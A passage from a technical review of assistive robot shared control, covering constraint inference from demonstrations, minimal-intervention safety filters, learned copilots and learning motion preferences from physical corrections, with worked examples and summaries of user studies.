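These errors rarely do equal harm. Let $p$ be the robot's belief in the constraint, $L_{\text{false}}$ the harm of enforcing it when the user doesn't want it, and $L_{\text{missed}}$ the harm of leaving it out when the user does. Enforcing it has an expected harm of $(1-p)L_{\text{false}}$, and leaving it out has an expected harm of $p\,L_{\text{missed}}$. The robot should therefore enforce the constraint when

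$$p > \frac{L_{\text{false}}}{L_{\text{false}} + L_{\text{missed}}}$$

If a full glass is passing over a laptop and a spill would be nine times as bad as a blocked tilt, the threshold is 0.1. If the glass is nearly empty and blocking the tilt would be nine times as bad, it is 0.9. After two motions the belief is 0.67, so the robot should hold the full glass level and let the user tilt the nearly empty one. Scobee and Sastry use one threshold for all candidates, which is reasonable for explaining recorded motions but too crude for deciding when to intervene. Their method also returns a single set of constraints, whereas the rule above needs a probability for each. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose estimating a probability distribution over candidate constraints, which would suit the rule better.

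A user can usually recover from a blocked tilt but not from a spill, which is a reason to set thresholds low. But if all of them are low, false constraints add up, and a robot that enforces many of them may not be able to move. *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which GPT-5.5 wrote constraints for robot tasks based on camera images. The researchers compared 100 outputs with reference constraints. Every wrong output was too strict and made the robot's planner return "no plan". Refusing to move is a safe way to fail for a robot working alone, but it would leave a user stuck halfway across the table with a glass.

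Partial help is a compromise that works only for brief errors. Suppose the robot cancels a share of any tilting input equal to its belief in the constraint, which is two thirds after two motions. A slip that would have tilted the glass by 20 degrees now tilts it by about 7, and nothing spills. If the user holds the stick over for longer, the glass still spills, but it takes three times as long. The same delay affects a user who wants to pour.

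### Resisting a constraint by hand

A robot can also help by pushing on the control the user is holding, with a force the user can overpower. Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared this with correcting the command directly. Twelve graduate students turned a handle to steer a simulated vehicle along a road. In one version, the computer replaced their heading with the best one within 22.5 degrees of it. In the other, the handle pulled toward the better heading, but the vehicle went where the student pointed it. The study didn't test constraint inference, because the assistance used a cost function learned from a person's driving, but staying on the road is the kind of limit a constraint would describe.

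Half of the trials used the right assistance. The rest used assistance learned on altered roads that were wider in places, so it was only roughly right. With the right assistance, direct correction took less effort on the easy road, and the vehicle left the hard road less often. With the less accurate assistance, the vehicle left both roads less often when the student only felt a force than with direct correction. The students showed no significant preference when the assistance was right, but on the hard road with the less accurate assistance, they preferred the force (p < .001) and felt more in control with it.

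For the glass, this suggests correcting the tilt directly when the constraint is nearly certain, and only resisting it with a force on the control when the constraint is in doubt. The force makes a false constraint less harmful, but it also protects the glass less well if the constraint is real. Scobee points out that the force has to come early because people need time to react, so it may not stop a sudden slip. The control must also be able to push back, which rules out a headrest switch or a sip-and-puff device, and the user must be strong enough to push against it.

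### Why the glass stayed level

Even a long record of level motions has several possible explanations. The user may have a rule against tilting the glass, or may prefer to keep it level but be willing to tilt it for a good enough reason. Or the task may never have required tilting. This is an identifiability problem, because different wishes can produce the same data.

The method detects the last possibility through its prediction of what an unconstrained user would do. If the robot expects such a user to tilt the glass in only 2% of motions, ten level motions make the constraint just 1.2 times as likely. Matching the factor of 35 from the earlier example would take about 177 level motions. In Scobee and Sastry's simulation, the method never inferred that one action was forbidden, because the action led up and away from the goal and hardly anyone would have chosen it. If a joystick has a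 separate mode for turning the wrist, a user who stays in the mode for moving the hand also keeps the glass level without trying. A robot that expects this user to tilt the glass in 30% of motions will then mistake an effect of the joystick's design for a constraint.

A rule and a preference are harder to tell apart. Suppose one user considers any tilt past 15 degrees as bad as 5 units of extra effort, and another refuses to tilt the glass that far. When tilting would save 3 units of effort, both usually keep the glass level. The robot can tell them apart only when tilting saves more than 5 units. For example, suppose a low shelf blocks the way, and keeping the glass level means going around it, which takes 8 more units of effort. The first user usually tilts the glass, and the second goes around.

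*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses a simplification that uses this overlap. The robot learns one combined reward, $\bar r = r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the reward for the task, $c$ measures violations and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. It then maximizes $\bar r$ without enforcing any constraint. This makes learning more stable, but the learned constraint is harder to carry over to other situations. With a penalty of 5, the robot in the shelf example would reproduce the second user's behaviour until the shelf appeared, and then spill the water.

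Demonstrations can also leave a cost function ambiguous, as in the earlier case of five demonstrations with the laptop always in the same place. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different settings can remove the ambiguity. It cites other researchers' experiments in which rewards learned from deliberately chosen settings transferred better than rewards learned from random ones. Its own algorithms also choose the settings, with guarantees about how much data they need. A robot with a glass could similarly look for situations in which a rule and a preference lead to different motions, but it would have to watch the user carry a full glass where tilting it is tempting.

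### A learned limit belongs to one robot

Even if the user does have a rule, the robot may learn the wrong limit. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that safe demonstrations can't distinguish states in which failure has happened from states in which it has become inevitable. A skilled driver avoids both hitting a tree and approaching it too fast to turn away, so a robot watching the driver learns to avoid both. The set containing both kinds of state is called a backward reachable tube. Unlike the tree's position, this set depends on how well the vehicle brakes and steers.

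For the glass, suppose the true limit is 15 degrees and the wrist is turning at 40 degrees per second. If the wrist can slow by 100 degrees per second every second, it needs another 8 degrees to stop, so at a tilt of 8 degrees a spill is unavoidable. A second wrist that brakes four times as hard needs only 2 degrees. A limit learned on the first wrist would prevent the second from making motions that are safe for it. A limit learned on the second would let the first reach 12 degrees at full speed and end up at 20. A constraint learned on one arm can therefore be too strict or too loose on another, even with the same user and glass.

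### Learning the limits of the user's body

Some constraints concern the person rather than the glass. *Online Learning of Human Constraints from Feedback in Shared Autonomy* (Zhu, Nguyen Le and colleagues, 2024) considers a robot and a person carrying a heavy object together. The person can lift only so high or for so long, and these limits change as they tire. Zhu and colleagues propose that the robot learn the limits during the task from the forces the person applies. A classifier would separate the joint motions the person can manage from those they can't.

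It isn't clear how the robot should interpret those forces. Zhu and colleagues assume that people push when they reach a physical limit. But their labelling rule treats a force above a threshold as a sign that the motion is feasible, because the person is taking part, and a weaker force as a possible sign that the person can't reach. Both interpretations are plausible, and the robot can't distinguish between them using force data alone.

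Zhu and colleagues had two people each carry an object with the robot five times. They took the differences in recorded forces between the two people and from run to run as evidence of different physical limits and some random variation. The two people may also have different habits. The experiment didn't train or test the proposed model, so it supports adapting the robot to each person but not this particular method.

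Another drawback of learning from resistance is that the robot learns about a limit only when things are already going badly. Scobee describes this problem for people who supervise robots and step in when something looks unsafe. Someone with weak arms would have to strain them before the robot learned the limit.

### Newer methods and the comparison with costs

Recent methods make more systematic use of what people avoid. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, track points on objects in depth video and consider two kinds of constraint: a minimum distance between a point and an object, and how closely the line between two points must follow a fixed axis. For a glass with points at its top and bottom, the second constraint uses the squared cosine of the angle between the glass and the vertical, so a tilt limit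 of 15 degrees means that this number must stay above 0.93.

The method then assumes that people would otherwise move the points as little as possible, and checks whether each constraint explains why they didn't. It gives every candidate a multiplier $\lambda_t \ge 0$ at each time step, with the condition

$$\lambda_t\, h(s_t) = 0$$

The multiplier can be positive only where the motion touches the limit, where $h(s_t) = 0$. It measures how much the person would gain if the limit were slightly looser. If someone tilts the glass to exactly 15 degrees to get it under a shelf and then goes around the rest of the way, the multiplier is positive. If loosening the limit would make no difference, Qiu and colleagues discard the candidate constraint. This guards against false constraints, but it also discards a user's firm rule if the user never meets a shelf.

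The method can also learn different limits for different stages of a task, and infer where one stage ends and the next begins. This is necessary when the user carries a glass level and then pours from it. Qiu and colleagues report that, both in simulation and on real hardware, their method led to safer and more successful plans than the alternatives they tested.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, describe a system that learns constraints without recordings of failures, so a robot could learn to carry a full glass without examples of spills. The system learns how the robot moves, then generates motions that are close to the demonstrated ones but would have scored better. Since the expert did not choose these, it treats them as probably forbidden. In simulation, this recovered the constraints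 more accurately and led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed data, some of which need examples of possible violations.

The reasoning assumes that the expert can carry out the better motion, which is doubtful for a joystick user. Someone who moves the glass in short, straight segments because the joystick has only two axes misses a smoother path at every step. A robot that assumed the user was avoiding those paths on purpose would learn many false constraints.

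Zhang and colleagues compared their system only with other constraint learners, so their results don't show whether learning a constraint is better than learning a cost. The survey of inverse constrained reinforcement learning also leaves this open, noting that a robot could learn a cost first and convert it into a constraint, but that this may be no simpler than learning the constraint directly. The argument for constraints is that a penalty that was high enough in earlier tasks may be too low in a new one. However, Qadri and colleagues' result limits how far a learned constraint can be trusted on a different robot.

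A person can also state the constraint. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (2026), one request asks for code that filters an operator's commands to a two-armed, wine-serving robot so that ideally nothing spills. The system writes the code, then revises it after inspecting videos and recorded commands. It doesn't have to infer why a bottle stayed level, but it still has to turn "don't spill" into limits on the motion. For example, a 15-degree limit on the bottle's tilt would prevent spills on the way to the cup, but it would also prevent pouring.

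## Keeping out of set regions without guessing the goal

If the limits are already specified, an assistant can enforce them without a set of candidate goals, a belief about which one the user has, or a model of how users choose their inputs. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) present such a controller in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*. It changes the user's command only when the command would make entering a forbidden region unavoidable, and then as little as possible. Because it doesn't predict the user's goal, it can't steer the robot toward a wrongly guessed one.

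### The smallest change that stays safe

At each time step, the controller solves

$$\min_{a}\ \lVert a - a_H \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{t+1} \in \mathcal{S}$$

Here $a_H$ is the user's command, $a$ is the command the robot executes, and $s_{t+1}$ is the robot's state one step later. $\mathcal{S}$ is a robust controlled invariant set, a set of states from which the robot can always stay safe. If the user's own command keeps the robot in $\mathcal{S}$, the smallest change is zero.

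Suppose a cart rolls toward a wall at 1 metre per second, and its brakes can slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second. It needs 1 metre to stop. A rule that only forbids touching the wall would let the cart travel at this speed half a metre away, where a crash is already certain. $\mathcal{S}$ excludes such states because it contains only the combinations of distance $d$ and speed $v$ that leave room to stop, which for these brakes means $d \ge v^2$. The set is "controlled invariant" because from every state in it, some command keeps the cart inside. It is "robust" if this holds for every disturbance within a stated range. For instance, if a sloping floor could weaken the braking to 0.4 metres per second every second, the cart would need 1.25 metres to stop, and the set would have to be smaller.

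The states outside the largest such set form the backward reachable tube that Qadri and colleagues describe. Here the designer specifies the wall's position and calculates the set for a particular cart, so changing the brakes requires a new calculation but no new demonstrations. The designer does this calculation before the task, and it covers the whole future, so the controller only has to look one step ahead as it runs.

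If the user holds the speed at 1 metre per second, the controller does nothing until the cart is 1 metre from the wall. Then it has to brake fully, because weaker braking would take the cart out of the set. If the cart can also move sideways, the controller leaves the user's sideways command unchanged throughout, since changing it wouldn't help the cart stop.

Going from no braking to full braking in one step may be the smallest safe change, but it is abrupt. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, argue that sudden overrides weaken a driver's sense of control. Their filter also looks for the smallest change to the user's command, but it limits how fast the safety margin can shrink:

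$$V(s_{t+1}) \ge \gamma\, V(s_t)$$

$V$ is the smallest distance to danger that would remain if the vehicle acted as safely as possible from now on, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. For the cart, $V = d - v^2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten commands per second, the cart starts braking gently 2 metres from the wall and never brakes at full force. The drawback is that the filter intervenes twice as far from the wall.

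Oh and colleagues compared this filter with a last-moment override and with no help in a car-racing simulator with 83 people. Drivers were safer and more satisfied with the filter than with no help, and they didn't lose control or comfort. Compared with the last-moment override, the filter improved control, comfort and satisfaction and was at least as safe. It also stayed closer to the driver's own command than the override, so it's unclear from this comparison whether the gentler start caused these improvements. "Minimal" can also refer to how often the assistant steps in. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan and colleagues (2022) limit the number of interventions instead of their size.

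### Passing on either side

A user can take different routes around a forbidden region in the middle of a table. Seen from above, any point outside a rectangular region is in front of it, behind it, to its left or to its right. Chaubey and colleagues write each condition as an inequality with its own on-off variable, and require at least one condition to hold. At each step, the controller picks the option that changes the user's command least, so the user can choose a side and later change their mind.

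In the detour example, suppose a designer forbids a square that extends 1.5 units in each direction from the laptop's center at (0, 5). A user who steers for (3, 5) or (−3, 5) never touches the square, so the controller passes every input on unchanged. The assistant with full authority, by contrast, never let the user pass on the left.

The method can still be stricter than necessary. Each of the four areas has its own invariant set, which contains only states from which the robot could stay in that area indefinitely. A robot cutting diagonally past a corner may be unable to stop while still in front of the region, but not yet be to the region's right. It is then in neither area's invariant set, so the controller has to slow it down earlier, even though it would have missed the corner. Zhou and Hauser's *CPI* proposes measuring a controller's conservativeness, permissiveness and amount of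 intervention separately, which would help compare such designs.

### The study with 66 people

Chaubey and colleagues tested the controller in a simulated game. Players used a joystick to accelerate a small circle through a maze-like space with five rectangular obstacles. They had to reach a series of goals as quickly as possible, and each goal appeared only after they reached the one before. The circle had momentum, and a collision sent it back to the last goal reached. Each of the 66 participants played once with the controller and once without, after two minutes of practice each time. One group started with the controller and the other without. Most participants were students, engineers or researchers, and 77% rarely used a joystick.

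Nobody hit an obstacle with the controller on. On a standard workload questionnaire, people reported less mental and physical demand, less effort, less frustration and more success with the controller (p < .001 for each), and they felt less rushed (p < .05). The study measured trust and perceived control with one statement each, "I felt safe avoiding obstacles" and "The agent accurately followed my actions", and people agreed more with both when the controller was on (p < .001). They also finished faster with it (p < .001), even though the unassisted times excluded trajectories with collisions and so included no delays from restarts.

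Chaubey and colleagues report significance levels but no effect sizes. With about 60 pairs of answers to each question, even a modest improvement can be highly significant, so the study shows the direction of the effects better than their size.

The result for control is odd, because without the controller the circle followed the joystick exactly. People may have judged whether the circle did what they meant, which it didn't when its momentum carried it into a wall. If so, their answers show that they didn't mind the corrections, but not that they noticed how much control they had given up. The result still differs from the first study of hindsight optimization, in which people finished faster but felt less in control.

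The controller also changed how people steered. One player wrote that with assistance, "I tend to choose more aggressive (and shorter) route". So part of the time saved came from players taking less care. This did no harm in a game where the controller knew every obstacle. People who played with the controller first were slower when they later played without it, despite the extra practice. Chaubey and colleagues suggest that they may have come to rely on it.

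Every player had the same instruction to be quick, so the game couldn't show what happens when users have their own preferences about the route. In *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) instead told 20 people to do whatever they liked with a balancing robot and a race car, as long as it stayed safe. A trial ended when the robot or car broke a safety limit or time ran out.

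Chaubey and colleagues also ran their controller on a Franka Panda robot arm, with a peg and a maze. The controller kept finding safe commands under the disturbances it allowed for, and the arm avoided collisions. This shows the method can run on a real arm, but the findings on workload and control come only from the game. The guarantee assumes that the designer knows how the robot responds to commands and that the response is linear, so that doubling a command doubles its effect.

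### Learning the corrections

Without such a model of the robot, an assistant can learn corrections by trial and error. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, trained a neural network, which they call a copilot, to add a correction $a_R$ to the user's command:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_R \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad J \ge J_{\min}$$

$J$ is the expected total reward from a flight, with later rewards counting less, and $J_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable value. The reward penalizes crashing and flying out of bounds and encourages slow, level flight. It doesn't depend on where the user wants to go. Because the requirement applies to an average, the copilot can still let a particular flight crash. Chaubey and colleagues' controller rules this out under its assumptions.

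Training the copilot took 100 million time steps, far too many for people to supply, so Schaff and Walter recorded novices, trained other networks to imitate them, and used those networks in place of human pilots. The same copilot then helped 16 people with two tasks on a simulated spacecraft, landing between two flags and flying to a floating target, without any information about which task they were doing. It significantly raised each person's success rate on both tasks, to an average of 90% for landing.

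These players also rated the copilot more responsive and more consistent than a placebo that never changed their commands. As in Chaubey and colleagues' game, people seem to have judged the vehicle by how it behaved rather than by how closely it followed their inputs.

A second study, with 16 people and a simulated drone, had weaker results. Eleven crashed significantly less often, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. The copilot often overrode people's commands in order to steady the drone, and more attempts ran out of time.

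This is clearer with simulated pilots. A noisy pilot acted at random half the time, a laggy pilot usually repeated its last action, and the imitators flew like novices. Each pilot in the table flies with a copilot that trained with the same kind of pilot, and each result comes from 1,000 flights.

| Task | Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
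| Landing | Noisy | 19.9% | 86.6% | 79.4% | 3.6% |
| Landing | Imitated novice | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 1.5% |
| Drone | Noisy | 77.2% | 91.7% | 21.2% | 0.2% |
| Drone | Laggy | 67.6% | 6.0% | 23.4% | 0.8% |
| Drone | Imitated novice | 1.8% | 0.3% | 90.0% | 0.1% |

The noisy pilot headed for the goal often enough that it usually succeeded once it stopped crashing. With a copilot, the imitated novices hardly ever crashed or reached the goal. For the laggy drone pilot, the copilot prevented most crashes by stabilizing the drone so strongly that the pilot rarely reached the target. If only crashes were counted, every row would look like a success.

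The copilot's results also depended on which pilot it had trained with. Schaff and Walter consider this a limitation, since real people adapt to an assistant in ways that a recorded stand-in doesn't.

*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a real robot arm for inserting pegs, meshing gears and threading nuts. The sixteen participants had higher success rates with the copilot, by up to 30% for nut threading. But Sha and colleagues added a reward for completing the specific task, so their copilot also helps toward an end state. With the peg, it steadies the hand directly above the object and lets the user decide when to grasp. This suits someone who wants to pick the peg up from above, but would probably hinder someone who wants to hold it from the side.

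### Help that ends at the boundary

An assistant that only enforces constraints lets the user keep any manner they can already express. In the earlier example, Chaubey and colleagues' controller would move the spoon at the user's speed unless that speed broke a limit the designer had set.

It also leaves the user with nearly all the work. Within the limits, a tremor still passes through to the arm, and someone with a two-axis joystick still has to switch modes to turn the wrist, a job that the assistant in Javdani and colleagues' feeding study took over. If the user in the detour example pushes straight toward cup A, the hand stops in front of the forbidden square at (0, 3.5). Steering slightly to the right makes the hand slide along the edge and past the corner, but the user has to supply that sideways motion. This may be too little help for people who can give only a few crude inputs.

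The controller keeps the hand out of only the regions that someone has specified. The user wanted to pass 3 units from the middle of the laptop, but the designer's square extends only 1.5, so the controller does nothing if the hand drifts in to 1.6. If nobody listed the laptop, the hand can pass over it. Someone has to state the user's preference, or the robot has to infer it, with all the difficulties of the full glass example. A user who has learned to rely on the controller, as some players in the game seem to have done, might take less care around an object that isn't on the list.

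Objects also move. If someone slides the laptop under the arm, the hand is now in a forbidden region, and the guarantee no longer applies because it assumes a safe starting state. Aalto University's *Human-in-the-Loop Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety for Teleoperated Robots*, a project that builds on the controller, lists real-time mapping and a way to split complicated regions into simple ones among the work to be done.

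### When the user wants to enter the region

Now suppose the user wants to close the laptop's lid. The hand stops at the edge of the square, and pushing harder only increases the difference between the user's command and the robot's motion. When the assistant infers the wrong destination, the user can often recover by steering against it, as people in the candy study did. Steering can't override a hard constraint, because it is designed to hold whatever the user does. The user also can't reach a cup at (0, 6), right behind the laptop, from any side, because it is inside the square.

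The designer could replace the constraint with a penalty, so that a user who keeps pushing can enter the region, but a long enough slip would also be enough to enter it. A switch that suspends the constraint is clearer, because the assistant doesn't have to infer from a push that the user wants an exception. But the switch adds a control for people who may be able to use only a few, and it leaves the laptop unprotected while the constraint is off.

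Not every limit needs such a switch. A limit that keeps the arm from striking the user's face should probably hold regardless of the input. But the square around the laptop is there because the user wanted it, so they should be able to remove it.

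## Pushing the arm to correct how it moves

A user who can reach the arm can also change how it moves by pushing it. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug of coffee from a cabinet to the table beside its user. The robot has the correct destination, but it carries the mug so high that the mug would break if it fell, so the user pushes the arm down.

Most robots treat such a push as a disturbance. They usually use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if springs tied it to its planned path. The arm gives way safely but rises again when the user lets go, so the user has to keep pressing until the mug arrives. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that people push an arm because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence of the right way to do the task. They observed that shared autonomy already corrected the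 robot's objective during a task, but only when that objective was a goal to reach. In their method, the robot is given the destination and learns how the user wants it to move there.

### From a push to new weights

The robot plans its path with a weighted sum of features, plus a term for the movement itself:

$$C_w(\xi) = E(\xi) + w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + \dots + w_k\Phi_k(\xi)$$

Here $E(\xi)$ penalizes movement to keep paths short, and $\Phi_i(\xi)$ is feature $i$ summed over all points on the path. The designer supplies the features, and the robot learns their weights. Bajcsy and colleagues write this as a reward to maximize, so their signs are opposite to those here.

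Planning with a belief over all possible weights would take too long while someone is pushing, so Bajcsy and colleagues use the same shortcut as hindsight optimization and keep only the best estimate of the weights.

A push acts on one point of the path, so the robot first has to guess the whole path the person had in mind. It bends its planned path $\xi_R$ at the point of the push. The neighbouring points move too, by less the further away they are, and both ends stay fixed. The result is the corrected path, $\xi_H$. The robot then assumes that the person prefers $\xi_H$ to $\xi_R$ but doesn't want to push harder than necessary. After some approximations, this gives a simple rule:

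$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha\,\big(\Phi_i(\xi_H) - \Phi_i(\xi_R)\big)$$

In this section $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how much the robot learns from one push. If the corrected path is lower than the planned one, the difference in height is negative, so the weight on height rises and the robot penalizes high paths more. The robot then replans with the new weights and follows the new plan for the rest of the task.

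### One push with two features

In this constructed example, the robot's hand carries a cup past a laptop on a straight path with five evenly spaced points. Every point is 40 centimetres above the table and 20 centimetres to the right of the laptop. The robot's two features are the sum of the heights and the sum of the sideways distances from the laptop. The weights on both features start at zero, so at first only the movement cost matters. This cost is half the sum of the squared steps between points. The learning rate is 0.25.

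The user wants the cup lower and doesn't mind how close it passes to the laptop. At the middle point they push the arm down 10 centimetres but also accidentally drag it 4 centimetres toward the laptop.

| Path | Height at each point (cm) | Distance from the laptop (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Corrected by the push | 40, 35, 30, 35, 40 | 20, 18, 16, 18, 20 |
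| New plan, both weights updated | 40, 32.5, 30, 32.5, 40 | 20, 17, 16, 17, 20 |
| New plan, only the height weight updated | 40, 32.5, 30, 32.5, 40 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 |

The push lowers the sum of the heights by 20 and the sum of the distances by 8, so the weights become 5 and 2. At the fourth point, an arm under impedance control would be heading back to 40 centimetres, an arm that only kept the bent path would be at 35, and the learning arm is at 32.5. It is lowest because it has inferred a penalty on height that applies everywhere, including at points the user didn't touch.

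The robot has made the same inference about the laptop. A positive weight on distance penalizes distance, so the robot now acts as if the user wanted the cup near the laptop.

### The first study

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint arm with ten people, all of whom had technical backgrounds. In each task, the arm carried a cup and made one mistake, either tilting the cup, carrying it too high or passing over a laptop. Each person corrected the arm both when it learned from the corrections and when it used impedance control alone.

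When the robot learned from their pushes, people pushed less hard and for less time, and its motion came closer to the desired one (p < .0001 for all three). Their average rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.70 to 5.10 on a seven-point scale, but they didn't find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

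The robot was unlikely to make the laptop mistake from the example in these tasks. Besides the penalty for moving, it knew only one feature in each task, the one that needed correcting, so it couldn't attribute a push to anything else. The experimenters also chose the desired motion and showed it to participants beforehand. The study therefore shows that learning from pushes works better than ignoring them when the robot already knows which feature the push is meant to correct.

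*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a longer article on the method, also compares the learning arm with one that keeps each bent path but learns no weights. In a simulated laptop task, the learning arm avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The other arm needed more corrections and more effort, because each push changed only the nearby part of the path.

### Preferences nobody has

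An arm with seven joints is hard to push in exactly one direction, and someone pressing a cup down can easily tilt it too. Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a remedy in a 2018 paper, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. Real users don't provide perfect corrections, according to the paper's abstract, as quoted in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a notice from CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley.

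The remedy assumes that a person wants to change only one feature at any moment. The robot picks the feature that the push changed most and updates only that feature's weight. The designer first has to put the features on a common scale, or the choice between height and tilt would depend on whether height is in centimetres or metres. In the example, height changed by 20 and distance by 8, so the robot lowers the cup and leaves its distance from the laptop alone, as in the last row of the table.

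*Physical Interaction as Communication* tested this rule on a simulated person who tended to pull the arm toward their body while pressing it down. On average, that person had to correct the robot for 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated only one. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two rules gave the same result.

The article reports a study with twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds. In one task the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers told participants which features the robot knew and which rule it was using.

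When both features were wrong, updating one weight at a time gave more accurate final weights (p < .0001). When only the height was wrong, the robot using this method kept the cup's angle closer to the desired one but learned the height less well (p < .001). This may have happened because some pushes changed the angle more than the height, so the robot discarded the height correction the person intended.

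In both tasks, the one-at-a-time robot changed its weights in the wrong direction less often, and people felt they had less to undo (p < .01). But they didn't push for less time or with less force, and the rule had no significant overall effect on how close the motion came to the ideal. The rule most clearly improved what the robot had learned by the end.

The rule works only if the intended change is the largest. Suppose the user in the example wants the cup only 3 centimetres lower and again drags it 4 centimetres toward the laptop. The sum of the heights falls by 6 and the sum of the distances by 8, so the robot learns only from the accidental change. Updating both weights would at least have lowered the cup.

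People can also push when they don't need to. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), a study in which 60 people supervised a pick-and-place robot, lists assumptions that earlier methods make, including that people intervene only when the robot's objective clearly differs from theirs and that they can tell in advance whether a correction is necessary. If the user pushes the arm away from the laptop just before it would have turned away on its own, the robot will learn to keep further away than the user wanted.

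### When the right feature is missing

Suppose the user wants the cup level, but the robot has no feature for tilt. The user twists the cup upright and lowers the arm by 3 centimetres in the process. The sum of the heights falls by 6, the weight on height rises by 1.5, and the next path runs 3 centimetres lower in the middle. Updating one weight at a time doesn't help, because height is the known feature that changed most. The cup still tilts, and the user now also has to push the arm back up.

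Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues address this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Before learning from a push, their robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. The two pushes are nearly the same if the user pressed straight down, but if the user twisted the cup, most of their effort changed none of those features. The robot's confidence is an estimate of $\beta$, like the one CASA later used for destinations, and it falls as more of the user's effort seems wasted.

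The robot converts this confidence into a probability $p$ that its features explain the push, and scales the update by it:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha\, p\,\big(\Phi_i(\xi_H) - \Phi_i(\xi_R)\big)$$

This is the original rule when $p = 1$, and the robot learns nothing when $p = 0$. If $p$ is 0.1 for the twist, the weight on height rises by 0.15 instead of 1.5, and the next path drops by 3 millimetres instead of 3 centimetres.

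To learn what high and low confidence look like, Bobu and colleagues recorded single pushes from twelve people who were trying to change the cup's angle, its height or its distance from a person. They then calculated the robot's confidence with and without the relevant feature on its list, and found it was significantly higher with the feature (p = .0017). Pushes meant to change a missing feature still changed the listed ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have picked up false preferences.

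Another twelve people then corrected a moving arm in four tasks. The cup was too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature it needed. Participants also had to correct any unwanted side effects. Each person worked with both a robot that scaled its learning and one that always learned fully.

When the robot lacked the feature, scaling brought its motion closer to the desired one (p = .001) and made the weights shift less (p = .0025). When the robot had the feature, scaling made no significant difference to either measure. People noticed less unintended learning (p = .0046) but didn't think the robot understood the task better or was more successful at it. Their judgment was reasonable, because scaling had only stopped the robot from learning something else, and it still couldn't represent what they wanted.

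A wrong feature can also explain a person's input well, as cup B did in the detour example. Bobu and colleagues found this when twelve people gave full demonstrations of moving a cup across a table while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from a person, and its confidence was rightly low for demonstrations from one starting position. From another, some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, and the robot became confident that those people wanted to avoid it.

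Low confidence can also be misleading. One of the robot's features was the total height of the hand along the path, and the best motion for that feature is to drop to the table at once. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt, although all twelve together pointed to the right feature. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. Someone with a tremor could therefore have the same problem with this method as with CASA.

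### Smaller mistakes that can last longer

A small difference in the input can send the hand to a different cup when there is a list of destinations, but with continuous weights the size of the mistake depends on the size of the slip. In the first example, a slip of 4 centimetres brought the new path 4 centimetres closer to the laptop. Pushing 4 centimetres the other way at the same point would return the weight to zero, provided the user didn't slip again.

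Like the belief, the weights are a running total of past inputs, but here the user can see the total change because each change in a weight moves the path. If the cup starts to drift toward the laptop, they can see the drift and stop it.

But a guess about a destination usually ends with the task, while a robot could keep its weights for the next one. Suppose the robot in the example later carries a cup past the same laptop on a path of eight steps instead of four, each as long as before. With a weight of 2 on distance, the middle of the new path is 16 centimetres closer to the laptop than the straight line is, and only 4 centimetres from the laptop. The accidental shift is four times as large as before, even though nobody has touched the arm during this task.

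The weight that the user did intend also carries over badly. On the longer path, a weight of 5 on height takes the cup from 40 centimetres down to the tabletop, although the user was satisfied with 30. The weight describes how much extra movement a lower path is worth, and a longer path can get lower with less extra movement per step. A limit such as "no higher than 30 centimetres" would have carried over unchanged. Real features and planners differ from this simple model. Bajcsy and colleagues measured only the task at hand and leave open how and when a robot should apply learned weights to new tasks.

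The method doesn't handle preferences about speed, even within one task. Bajcsy and colleagues give "moving the glass slowly" as an example of what the weights could describe. But they say that preferences about timing would need a different way of inferring the intended motion, since their method bends the path without changing when the arm reaches each point. In Bobu and colleagues' study, the planner gave every path the same total duration, so the arm moved faster on longer paths, and a user who pushed such an arm into a wide detour around a laptop would also make it carry the coffee faster.

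### Continuous destinations

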